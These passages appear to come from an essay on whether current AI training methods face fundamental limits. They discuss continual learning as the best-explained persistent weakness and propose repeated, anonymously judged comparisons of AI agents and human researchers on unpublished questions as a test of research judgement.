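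The most convincing case for a fundamental limit would combine a persistent failure with an explanation of it. For example, networks fail in experiments to find a secret subset of bits, and a theorem explains why. Among the weaknesses that The Decoder lists from the AAAI report, the lack of continual learning comes closest to meeting this standard. It has persisted through every increase in model size, and the reason is well understood, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. But that explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to keep training the model without damaging its old abilities. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the weaknesses in long-term planning and causal reasoning, which are also on the list.

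Research judgement would suit such a test. Researchers could repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with a few hundred unpublished questions, anonymous judging and human competitors, and run it again whenever developers change how they train their models. If the agents' engineering kept improving but judges still rejected their conclusions far more often than people's, even after several changes to the models' size, data and training, that would be strong evidence of a limit on those methods. If the agents began to do as well as the human researchers, the methods would not have that limit.
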